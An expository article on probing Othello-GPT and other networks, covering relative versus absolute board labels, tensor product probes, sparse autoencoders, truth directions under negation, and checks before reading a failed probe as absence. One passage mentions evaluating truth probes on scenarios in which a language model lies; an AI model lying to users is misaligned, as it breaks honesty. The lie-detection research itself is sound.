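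Othello has other symmetries, such as rotation, that a network can't exploit in this way. Rotating the board changes which squares are legal, so the network has to keep track of orientation, whereas swapping the colours along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a task-relevant dimension along which a model learns to tell inputs apart. By that definition, "mine or yours" is a feature but "black or white" is not, since colour doesn't affect the legal moves once ownership is fixed. They also interpret the three relative labels as matching the game's structure from a player's viewpoint.

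The symmetry explains why relative labels are useful, but it does not prove that training would produce them. Anyone who knew the rules could have made the argument in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues call the labels "perfectly sensible" only in hindsight. Other descriptions would also be enough to find the legal moves, such as a list of the lines along which the player can capture. Relative labels are also inconvenient for a program that updates a board step by step, because every disc that does not flip changes its label on each move. A transformer avoids this problem by computing the board afresh at every position. Cao and colleagues plot how the decoded state of a square changes after each turn, and they attribute the constant switching of unflipped discs to the labelling convention, not to the model.

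How Nanda found the labels also counts against the objection. He got them from a neuron before he had trained any probe, so he did not try label after label until one worked. At that stage, the labels were only a guess that fitted the 30 positions it came from. Better evidence came later, when a probe trained on one player's turns also worked on the other's and when newly trained networks gave the same result.

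The edits are the strongest evidence that the relative board is the model's own description, because they test what the later layers respond to, and the same "mine" vector worked on both players' turns. But the edits work equally well under two descriptions of the same part of the activations. Two directions per square determine the probe's answer, and a researcher can describe them as encoding either three states or two separate facts: whether the square is occupied and, if so, by whom.

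### "Moderate evidence" for linear representations

Nanda called the result "moderate evidence" that models represent features as directions that can vary independently. He considered it real evidence because the outcome had been in doubt. This also partly answers the worry that the hypothesis could never be proved wrong, since once Nanda had proposed specific labels, his probes could have scored no better than before and the edits could have had no effect.

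Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation without saying what it would represent. No number of failed probes could refute that prediction, so one success is weaker evidence for it than if he had named the labels in advance. The hypothesis was still useful for deciding where to look next, since it suggested that a failed linear probe might be testing for the wrong property.

Nanda also lists reasons for caution about extending the result to language models. Othello is much simpler than language and has an exact solution. He thinks Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than it needs, whereas language models always have too few. At two dimensions per square, the board would take up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, which is a large share but feasible when the only task is to predict legal moves. A language model has to track far more properties than it has dimensions, and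 the Othello-GPT result does not show whether features would still be this easy to separate under that constraint.

Later Othello networks reproduce the result, but they are trained on the same game, so the same symmetry makes relative labels convenient. Lee and colleagues cite work on language-model features that do not fit single directions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on a helix. A linear probe can often read one value from such a shape without revealing the shape.

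### One description or several?

Lee and colleagues found in May 2026 that the 192 directions of the linear probe for Othello-GPT factor into a smaller set of parts. Their tensor product probe has one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them with a table that depends on the position:

score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c).

Here r_s is a vector of 52 numbers for square s, and f_c is a vector of two numbers for label c. Both stay the same in every position. B is a 52-by-2 matrix, and each of its entries is a weighted sum of the activations. Lee and colleagues call B the binding matrix because it records which label goes with which square. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in r_s and in f_c separately.

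To read a square, the probe uses r_s to combine the rows of B into two numbers and then compares these with the three label vectors. Suppose the label vectors are (−1, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for yours. The scores would then be:

| Two numbers for the square | Empty | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The first number encodes whether the square is occupied, and the second encodes who owns the disc. Lee and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained label vectors, where the main axis separates empty from occupied squares and the second axis separates mine from yours.

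A single number per label could not pick out all three labels. If the label values were −1 for yours, 0 for empty and 1 for mine, the score would be that value times one number b for the square. "Mine" would score highest when b is positive and "yours" when b is negative, so "empty" could at best tie, when b is 0. With any other three values, the label with the middle value has the same problem. This matches the result that accuracy is high only with at least two label dimensions.

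The probe has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

parameters, against 98,304 for the linear probe, and both reach 99% accuracy. In a separate comparison by Cao and colleagues, with the same data and training procedure for both, the tensor product probe scored 99.20% and the linear probe 99.37%.

Of the 41,722 parameters saved, 32,768 come from dropping the linear probe's redundant third direction for each square, which has nothing to do with shared structure. The two directions per square that determine that probe's answers take only 65,536 weights. The other 8,954 parameters are saved by describing the 64 squares with 52 numbers each. This compression is real but modest, since the smaller probe extracts 104 numbers from the activations instead of 128.

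Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression of the linear probe would do as well as the tensor product probe. They used truncated singular value decomposition to approximate the linear probe's weights by combinations of k shared directions. With k = 80, the approximation has about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, but accuracy falls to 85%. Reaching 99% takes k = 120 and about 50% more parameters. But this method preserves the weights as closely as possible without regard to accuracy, so a probe trained from the start with 80 shared directions might do better.

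High accuracy does not show that the network's own representation has these parts. In another control, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations with artificial ones. They drew a random vector for each of the 192 pairs of square and label, and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. A tensor product probe reached 99% accuracy on these too, although the artificial representation had no shared structure.

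The square vectors are more informative. About 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch on the board, a much larger share than in the controls. Lee and colleagues also measured how well the row and column gaps between two squares predict the similarity of their vectors. The gaps explained 54% of the variation for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial code, and 3% on boards with randomly chosen contents. So some of the geometry comes from the probe and the kinds of boards that occur in play, but most of it seems to come from the network.

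Parts of this geometry still depend on the fit. Anyone can stretch or rotate the label vectors and compensate in the weights that produce B without changing any score. When Cao and colleagues refitted the probe with different random seeds, an angle between its label vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° with no change in accuracy. They therefore plot differences between scores, which these changes do not affect. The square vectors can be stretched or rotated in the same way, so the comparison with similarly trained controls means more than the 54% on its own.

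Editing the network through the tensor product probe changed its moves about as reliably as adding linear directions. So did editing through a third version, which uses eight row vectors and eight column vectors in place of the 64 square vectors. The tests support all three descriptions but don't show which one is the network's own, so Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT represents its board as a tensor product.

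### Methods that start without board labels

Sparse autoencoders offer a different way to answer the relabelling objection, since nobody has to give them labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector by a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where the dᵢ are directions it learns, the fᵢ are strengths that cannot be negative, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many directions at once. If "D4 is mine" is one of the network's basic features, the method might be expected to find it unprompted.

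The first attempt to find the board state with a sparse autoencoder, in 2024, mostly failed. It used a separately trained Othello network and an autoencoder with 1,024 features. Supervised probes could identify 180 of the 192 square states, all but those of the four centre squares. Single autoencoder features identified only nine, and all nine separated empty squares from occupied ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports 33 after changes to the autoencoder's design and the layer it used. The paper attributes the low count to the requirement that a single feature identify a square's state whenever that state occurs and only then.

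Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, separated the two demands. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the sixth layer of the released Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the best single feature for each square state and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction accepts any feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it is active, even if it misses most cases, and rebuilds the board from all such features together. It scores only occupied squares. The best results were:

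| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features together encode nearly the whole board, but individual features do not correspond to single squares. The penalty on active features may explain this. An average position has about 34 discs, so a dictionary with one feature per disc would need about 34 active at once, while a single feature for a common arrangement of several discs incurs a smaller penalty. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that activations in an Othello network need unusually many features, sometimes approaching 128 in a network with 128 dimensions, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of earlier work on a language model. The activations can therefore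 be divided up well either by the 64 squares or by groups of discs.

The autoencoder results match the probe results on viewpoint. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable features usually describe the board relative to the player to move, in both chess and Othello. For instance, a chess feature would mean "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Nobody supplied "mine" and "yours" as labels, so this is independent support for the relative board. It rests on inspecting features, though. The scores in the table cannot confirm it because Karvonen and colleagues, to avoid complications, used only activations from just before White's moves, where "mine" always means white and the two sets of labels are the same.

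Methods that don't use labels still depend on people's choices. Karvonen and colleagues note that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions, since people wrote the list of board properties. The type of autoencoder matters too. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, each using roughly 180 to 260 features at a time, and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favours autoencoders over linear probes, arguing that probes mainly detect features useful for classification. Probes scored higher than autoencoders in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, but those scores measure agreement with the same properties that the probes learned from labels.

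### Comparing networks with each other

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) take another approach, which uses neither labels nor dictionaries. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations, do not reveal how a network arranges its information as a whole, and detect only some of the properties a world model should have, leaving out spatial relations. For Othello-GPT, the edits largely answer the first criticism, and Lee and colleagues' square vectors partly answer the other two.

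Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and tested whether they had learned similar representations. They looked for a matrix W that would map one model's final-layer vectors F₁ as closely as possible onto another's, F₂, for the same games. They first fitted W on matched positions from 1,000 games. They also trained W without matched positions, by making the two sets of vectors hard to tell apart. For the seven pairs of models they report, the average cosine similarity after alignment on random games was 74% to 93% with matched positions and 73% to 97% without.

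They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probe results. However, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top prediction was illegal 27% to 38% of the time. Final-layer vectors also feed directly into the move scores, so models that learn to make similar predictions should align to some extent even without an internal board. The main results don't include untrained networks, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared inputs alone.

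The alignment test could in principle give evidence about viewpoint, because a linear map cannot turn relative labels into absolute ones. A network that stored only mine and yours would align poorly on disc ownership with one that stored only black and white. But the similarity score is an average over whole vectors, which mixes ownership with everything else in the final layer, so a score of 80% or 90% does not show whether two networks agree about the discs or which viewpoint they share.

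## Has the choice of labels changed probing results in other models?

Linear probes missed the disc colours in Othello-GPT because the direction for a black disc reverses each time the turn changes. The side to move is a context variable, a fact about the input that affects what a direction means. Other networks have context variables too, such as the player to move in chess, the rules of the game, or the word "not" in a sentence. Several of these have changed what linear probes could read, though rarely in the same way as the side to move.

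### When a change of context defeats a linear probe

Suppose a yes-or-no property, scored +1 or −1, lies along the unit vector d₁ in one context and along d₂ in another, and both contexts are equally common. A probe trained only in the d₁ context learns weights along d₁. In the other context its score is the property times d₁·d₂, which is cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A probe trained on both contexts does best with weights along d₁ + d₂, and the distance of each point from its cut is

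√((1 + cos θ) / 2).

| cos θ | Trained in one context, tested in the other | Distance from the cut when trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | 1 |
| 0 | Does no better than chance | 0.71 |
| −1 | Gives the opposite answer every time | 0 |

In Othello-GPT, the directions for disc colour on Black's turns and on White's turns have a cosine close to −1. A linear probe trained on all the data loses the signal completely only at −1, and still finds a weaker signal when the directions are at right angles. These figures are only a guide, because real activations also carry other features and noise.

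### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained networks to predict the next character of written chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes: blank, or one of six kinds of piece in white or black. These labels are absolute, although Karvonen describes the result as a "my / their" board. One set of probes read the activations at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to move, and another set read them at the space before Black's move. The side to move never changes within a set, so a white piece is always "mine" in the first set and always "yours" in the second.

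The separate probes were right on 98.0% to 99.2% of squares, depending on the network, compared with about 71% for untrained networks. A single white-or-black probe for all moves was right on 86%, which leaves about nine wrong squares per board, compared with about one or fewer for the separate probes. Karvonen does not specify the network or layer for the 86% figure. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) later repeated the separate probes on 10,000 test games and got 99.1% for an 8-layer network and 99.6% for a 16-layer one.

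The side to move therefore seems to matter in chess as well, but the loss of 12 or 13 points is only about half of Othello's. One likely reason is that a chess piece's square is a good clue to its colour. The calculation for Othello assumed that a disc's relative label m is independent of the side to move p, so that the average colour on a square is zero. That assumption fails on the chess square a1, because White's rook often stays there for much of the game. The rook is "mine" on White's turns and "yours" on Black's, so a probe can output "white" every time without using the relative label. If this explanation is right, the errors should cluster in the middle of the board, where either side's pieces may stand.

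Splitting the positions by player is also a weaker test than relabelling them, because each set of probes can find its own directions. Karvonen doesn't report a transfer from one player's turns to the other's like the one Nanda found in Othello, or a single probe with relative labels for all moves. The two sets of probes also read activations at different characters, a full stop and a space, which may explain part of the drop to 86%.

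Karvonen's edits show that the network uses the directions. To delete a piece that the network was about to move, Karvonen subtracted the direction for that piece on its square. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the next moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% before the edit. An edit like this can work on one player's turns whether or not the same direction works on the other player's.

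The rules of chess make relative labels less useful to a network than the rules of Othello do. In Othello, swapping the colours along with the turn leaves every legal move on the same square. In chess, a white pawn on e4 advances to e5 and a black one to e3, so the board must also be flipped vertically. "My pawn on e4" therefore doesn't determine where the pawn can advance unless the side to move is also known. Karvonen guesses that the network learns one procedure for choosing moves and reuses it for both players. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) decided against relative labels because White and Black follow very different strategies.

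Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games and probed it with the same 13 absolute classes. Accuracy rose from 0.78 at the embeddings, the vectors that enter the network's first layer, to 0.95 at layers 6 to 8. This suggests that absolute labels work well, but the paper gives two different descriptions of how the probes were trained. An appendix describes five probes for each square and layer, one for each phase of a move: White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination, and promotions. Every phase except promotion fixes whose turn it is, so for those probes "white or black" and "mine or yours" differ only in name. The main text instead describes training on the last five tokens of each game, which would mix the players' turns.

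The 0.95 would be an exception to the Othello pattern if it came from mixed positions, but it has no bearing on the choice of labels if it came from separate probes. The edits, at least, seem to have used separate probes, since the probe for black pieces came from a single phase.

Other work on board games has adopted the relative labels without retesting them. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) probed a network trained on checkers for mine, yours and empty. They found accuracy well above that of untrained networks but did not try black and white labels. Among these board-game studies, Karvonen's 86% comes from the only direct comparison outside Othello.

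### One network, several sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues used relative labels throughout, and the context variable in their networks is the set of rules. They trained each mixed network on two games, and many move sequences are legal in both but lead to different boards. For these sequences, whether "D4 is mine" is true depends on which game's rules the experimenter uses to label the boards.

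The choice of labels mattered most for a network trained on both standard Othello and the variant that removes trapped discs. On move lists legal in both games, probes after layer 5 were about 99% accurate with labels from the standard rules and about 67% accurate with labels from the variant, even though the variant's probes work well on ordinary games of the variant. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of the variant's 20 million training games to still be legal under the standard rules at move 10, so treating such lists as standard Othello barely hurts a network's predictions.

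This resembles the 2022 failure, but converting the labels cannot fix it. In Othello-GPT, the side to move is enough to convert a relative board into an absolute one. Here, the standard board does not determine the variant's board, because a black disc that has flipped to white and back looks the same as one that never flipped, whereas the variant would have removed it at the first capture. The network seems not to have computed most of the variant's board. It can compute more of that board than it normally does, since accuracy on the variant's labels at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4% when Chawla and colleagues pushed the activations towards the variant at layer 2.

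The variant in which only the outermost trapped discs flip stays compatible with standard Othello for longer, and a network trained on both games represents both boards. The two games' probe directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and they differ most on the squares where the boards are most likely to disagree. From layer 5 on, a linear probe can also predict which game is being played with about 90% accuracy. This context variable has its own direction, and editing it changes the moves the network predicts. Among moves legal in only one of the games, standard Othello's share of the probability was 0.48 without an edit, 0.68 after an edit towards standard Othello, and 0.01 after an edit towards the variant.

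A third pair of games had identical rules but different tokens, so the token for one square in the first game named a different square in the second. The directions that the probes found for the same disc were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.03. By the calculation above, a probe trained on one game should recover almost none of the board state in the other, although a probe trained on both could recover it in both. A single rotation per layer aligned the directions, with a cosine of 0.98. Rotations in 512 dimensions can produce substantial alignment by chance, but random directions reached only 0.68 in the same test. The sign change in Othello is the simplest case of such a rotation.

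Move number can be a context variable for editing a network's board state as well as for reading it. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks on versions of Othello without flips, and a single probe decoded the board at every step. But in the version that also replaces outflanking with a simpler, adjacency-based placement rule, their edits of single discs succeeded only when they fitted the editing method to one move number at a time. They point out that in the version with the standard placement rule, a square's location determines its disc's colour, so the games contain no examples of how a disc of the other colour there would affect play.

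### Truth and the word "not"

The closest parallel to the Othello case comes from language models, where several groups have trained linear probes on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler investigated why in *Truth is Universal* (2024) and found that true and false statements separate along one direction when the statements are affirmative and along another when they contain "not".

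Whether a sentence contains "not" is called its polarity, and it plays the part of the side to move. The four versions of one fact show how:

| Sentence | True? | Contains "not"? | True without the "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Yes |

If truth is coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and polarity as +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones, the last column is truth times polarity, just as a disc's relative label is its colour times the side to move. The last column matches truth on affirmative sentences and is its opposite on negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two properties.

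*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses these four forms to define two directions in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Let t_A be the average activation for true affirmative sentences minus the average for false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated sentences. Then

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N  
t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

The general direction t_G separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true and false sentences swap sides when "not" appears. Only t_G would remain if t_A and t_N were the same, and only t_P if they were exact opposites. In the second case, a linear probe trained on all the sentences would fail, as it does for colour in Othello.

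In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that language models move from one case towards the other as they process a sentence. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated versions. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is the wrong way round. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements and had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones.

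An AUROC near 0 means the probes still separate the sentences almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Swapping the labels of the negated sentences turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the same probes would score about 1 if the labels marked whether each sentence is true without its "not". In effect, the early "truth" probes had learned a direction in these layers that represents whether the city and the country belong together.

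In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions found there is a stage in the processing, not a permanent feature of how language models represent truth. The comparison covers four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

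*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found strong generalisation across simple logical changes to a statement. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the result fits the layer-based explanation because each model was probed at a single middle layer.

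Bürger and colleagues addressed this by modelling polarity explicitly instead of relabelling the statements. Their classifier learns both directions from simple labelled sentences. According to *Truth is Universal*, it was right on 94% of simple statements and 95% of more realistic scenarios in which a language model lies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression on those scenarios.

The wording of the prompt is another context variable. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions in the two settings were almost at right angles, and in some layers probes trained on plain statements did much worse on statements that followed the question. The labels don't need to change, since the property is the same in both settings. The calculation above suggests training on both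 kinds of prompt.

### Exclusive-ors that a network computes itself

The middle layers of these language models contain a direction for the truth of the whole sentence, so earlier layers must have combined the bare claim with its polarity. Othello-GPT doesn't take the corresponding step for colour. Combining features this way may be common in language models, since Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found in 2024 that some of them make exclusive-ors of features linearly readable.

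A single neuron can do this. If a and b are features that are each +1 or −1, then

ReLU(a + b) = ½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab.

The formula correctly gives 2 when both features are +1 and 0 in the other three cases. The last term, the product, is the exclusive-or up to a sign. Once the neuron has added its output to the residual stream, a linear probe can subtract the separate a and b terms and keep the product. The same kind of term appears for any neuron that takes both features as input and is active in some of the four cases but not all. A network could therefore make exclusive-ors linearly decodable as a by-product, even if it never uses them.

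Yet a linear probe can't decode the disc colours in Othello-GPT. Evidently few of its neurons respond to both the owner of a disc and the side to move, or their product terms are too weak or cancel out. A plausible reason is that once the network has worked out who owns each disc, the side to move is no further help in finding legal moves, whereas a sentence's truth does depend on whether it contains "not".

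When a network does make such products linearly decodable, the choice of labels matters less, because linear probes can decode both versions of the property. But if every training example has b = +1, then a and ab are identical, and the probe may learn either one or a mixture of the two. It may then fail when b changes, as the truth probes trained only on affirmative statements did.

### A code that relabelling does not make linear

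Some networks store information in a form that no known set of labels makes linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest ones stored tokens from different positions along the same directions but at very different magnitudes. Larger networks learned linear codes for the same task.

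A toy version with one dimension shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be three items in a sequence, each +1 or −1, and let the network store only

h = 4y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃.

| h | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| y₂ | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| y₃ | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Each sequence has its own value of h, so h preserves all the information about the sequence. A linear probe can only choose a cut-off value of h. It can predict y₁ perfectly, but y₂ for at most six of the eight sequences and y₃ for at most five.

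New labels do not help, because any three yes-or-no facts that together identify all eight sequences must each split them into two groups of four, and a cut-off on h can make only one such split, between −1 and 1. An experimenter could still define a label like "h is greater than 6" and read it linearly, but the relabelling objection applies most clearly to such a label, because it describes no single item of the sequence.

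In Othello, the whole board is linearly decodable when the side to move is constant, because each direction then has a fixed meaning. In the toy code, a constant y₁ makes y₂ readable, but y₃ is readable only when both y₁ and y₂ are constant, so the number of contexts grows with the length of the sequence. With a vocabulary of 60 tokens, a probe for the fourth item might need 60³ = 216,000 separate cases. The cut-off changes between these cases because the larger items shift everything below them, but the direction never reverses as it does for colour in Othello.

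Csordás and colleagues have direct evidence for this nonlinear code. They learned a scale for each position and used it to read and change the stored tokens, so they did not infer the code from failed probes alone.

Poulis and colleagues probed for the truth of equations with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the probe's AUROC at layer 25 was only 0.59, close to chance. They cannot rule out that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly. But they did not test whether the model could judge such equations in its own output, so it may not have worked out the answer at all.

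## What should be checked before a failed probe is read as absence?

A failed probe means only that one type of classifier, reading one layer at one position, with one set of labels and a certain amount of data, did no better than some baseline. Changing any of these could change the result. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the dependence explicit by writing a probe's score as

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P),

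where g is the probe, f is the network, D_O is the data that trained the network and D_P is the data for the probe, including its labels. For Othello-GPT, new labels in D_P raised the best linear score from 75.0% to 99.6%.

Researchers have often concluded too much from low probe scores. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), who took low accuracy to suggest that information "is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues (2017) wrote that a property is not encoded if no classifier can predict it, then weakened this to "not encoded in a useful way".

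### Three different claims

The table applies three claims to the disc colours in Othello-GPT.

| Claim | Meaning | Support in the 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes fail | Training found no weighted sum that separates black discs from white ones | Strong: the probes did poorly after all eight layers |
| The code is nonlinear | The network keeps the board in a form that no weighted sum can read | Weak: the nonlinear probe might have been combining linear features |
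| The concept is absent | The activations hold nothing from which a probe could recover the colours | None: nonlinear probes recovered them, and edits through those probes changed the moves |

Li and colleagues first reported that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form. They never claimed that the representation was absent, but a researcher who trained only linear probes could have concluded that it was. Those probes did only a few points better on the trained network than on the untrained one, which would have made it plausible that the network barely tracks colours and picks its moves from surface statistics.

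A failed linear probe is also not evidence that a concept is encoded nonlinearly. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on a range of concepts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Where linear probes failed, the nonlinear ones were mostly near chance too. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a linear probe can fail even when the structure is present.

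The following checks run roughly from cheap to expensive.

### Score each class separately

A failed probe's existing predictions can be scored separately for each class, without new training. Li and colleagues reported one figure for black, white and empty together. Separate scores would probably have shown that the probe failed on the colours and not on the whole board.

The empty squares would also have served as a positive control, a test of whether a method can find something known to be there. The probes learned to detect empty squares and to tell the disc colours apart from the same activations and games, so their success with empty squares makes a training fault an unlikely reason for their failure with colour.

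However, class scores can't show why a probe failed. Colour scores can be near chance either because the network doesn't represent who owns each disc or because it represents ownership relative to the player to move.

### Compare with a floor, and check that success was possible

In 2022, a baseline built from who placed each disc would have been a harder test than the untrained network, and the linear probes would not have clearly beaten it. That result would have made the failure on absolute labels more convincing without suggesting that other labels would work. A researcher who stopped there would have wrongly become more confident that the board state was not linearly decodable.

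A floor also shows whether a probe had room to score above it. In Othello, the floor was 20 points below perfect accuracy. Garg found far less room in a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 91% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording revealed the attribute. Garg concludes that the scores cannot show whether the model represents its users.

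A probe's score can also fall because the best possible score has fallen. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity that the calculation needs. When random error came to dominate the studies, the probe's R², the share of variation it explains, dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest R² that the full input allows also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the baseline and this maximum before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score came from the data, not from a worse representation.

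Too few examples can hide a concept as well. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, consider an auditor who wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. Suppose she tests 100 sentences, 50 from each class, and only 5% contain any sign of gender. Suppose also that the model represents those signs perfectly. In a pair with one sentence from each class, the probe ranks the two correctly if either has a sign of gender, and guesses if neither does, which happens in 0.95² = 90.25% of pairs. The expected AUROC is therefore

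0.0975 + 0.9025 × ½ = 0.549.

A probe with no information at all scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.058, so the auditor cannot tell a perfect representation from none. By the formula of Hai and Li, detecting a score of 0.55 in 80% of audits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes

(1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × 0.05²) ≈ 824

test sentences. With fewer, they say, she should report "underpowered", not "unbiased".

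This calculation would not have helped with Othello. It starts from the distance between the centres of the two classes, and the centres for black and white discs nearly coincide in Othello-GPT because each colour is "mine" about half the time. The formula would have given an enormous sample size, although relabelling the existing data was enough.

The choice of layer should also be checked. Hai and Li probed every layer of two older language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, on text where only some sentences had markers. The best layer always scored higher than the last, by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points.

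### Train a probe on each context

Splitting the data by a candidate context variable, such as whose turn it is, and training a probe on each part takes a few extra training runs. In 2022, separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns would both have been nearly perfect, with nearly opposite weights for each square, as Nanda found a year later. Their accuracy would have ruled out the absence of a linear representation, and the reversed weights would have suggested labeling squares relative to the player to move.

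A probe can also score far below chance when tested outside the context it was trained in. Garg reports results for published probes that were trained to detect truth in statements that one number is larger than another, then tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, accuracy was 7%, where guessing gives 50%. As with negated statements, a score this low suggests that the labels are reversed. The reversal may come from the wording, since a classifier that saw only the text got every answer wrong.

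Splitting the data by context and training a probe on each part can miss a context that nobody thinks to list. Ten yes-or-no variables also allow ten single splits and 45 splits by pairs, and each split leaves less data for each probe. High accuracy within many small parts is weak evidence of a linear code, because even a curve looks straight in short pieces. A probe that is trained on one part and also works on another, as between Black's and White's turns, is stronger evidence.

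### Find out what the nonlinear probe combines

If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one on the trained network but not on an untrained one, the labels depend on something the network has learned. In 2022, the gap after layer 7 was 20.5 percentage points on the trained network and 2.5 on the untrained one. This difference would have been a good reason to look inside the nonlinear probes.

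One approach would have been to compare the probes for the 64 squares. If each probe uses two hidden units to multiply the disc's owner by the side to move, the weights of those units combine a direction u for the owner with a direction v for the side to move. Only u differs between squares, so the direction that the 64 sets of weights share most strongly should be v, and the model's activation along v would change sign with every move. This might not work on real probes, because their 128 hidden units allow much messier solutions.

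A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes is harder to interpret. Hai and Li compared linear probes with small neural networks in 72 settings, using 300 sentences in each. The neural networks beat the linear probes by more than 0.005 AUROC in only four settings, and detected the attribute in 53 settings, compared with 69 for the linear probes. The networks were too flexible for 300 examples. Hai and Li therefore advise against using nonlinear probes to strengthen a weak audit, but they treat a nonlinear probe that outperforms a linear one as a sign that the linear probe is inadequate.

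### Ask which variables the task makes useful

One check, which takes knowledge of the task but no computing, is to find changes to the input that leave the correct output the same, and then find quantities that those changes don't affect. A network can rely on such a quantity without tracking the parts it is made of.

In Othello, the symmetry between the two colours leads directly to the relative labels, so this check alone could have suggested them in 2022. Nanda later saw the same observation in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go.

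A symmetry shows which variables would be useful but not whether a network has learned them, and tasks such as predicting text rarely have exact symmetries. Researchers can also misjudge what is relevant. Belinkov warns that choosing properties in advance can bias the conclusions. In an appendix on probing, Nanda and colleagues list choosing features as a separate difficulty from determining whether the network uses a feature and whether an expressive probe itself computes it.

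### Look at neurons and unlabelled features

Inspecting the network can turn up labels that nobody has proposed, as it did when Nanda examined the neuron for C1. It is slower and less predictable than the other checks, and Nanda thinks he was lucky that his project was so fruitful.

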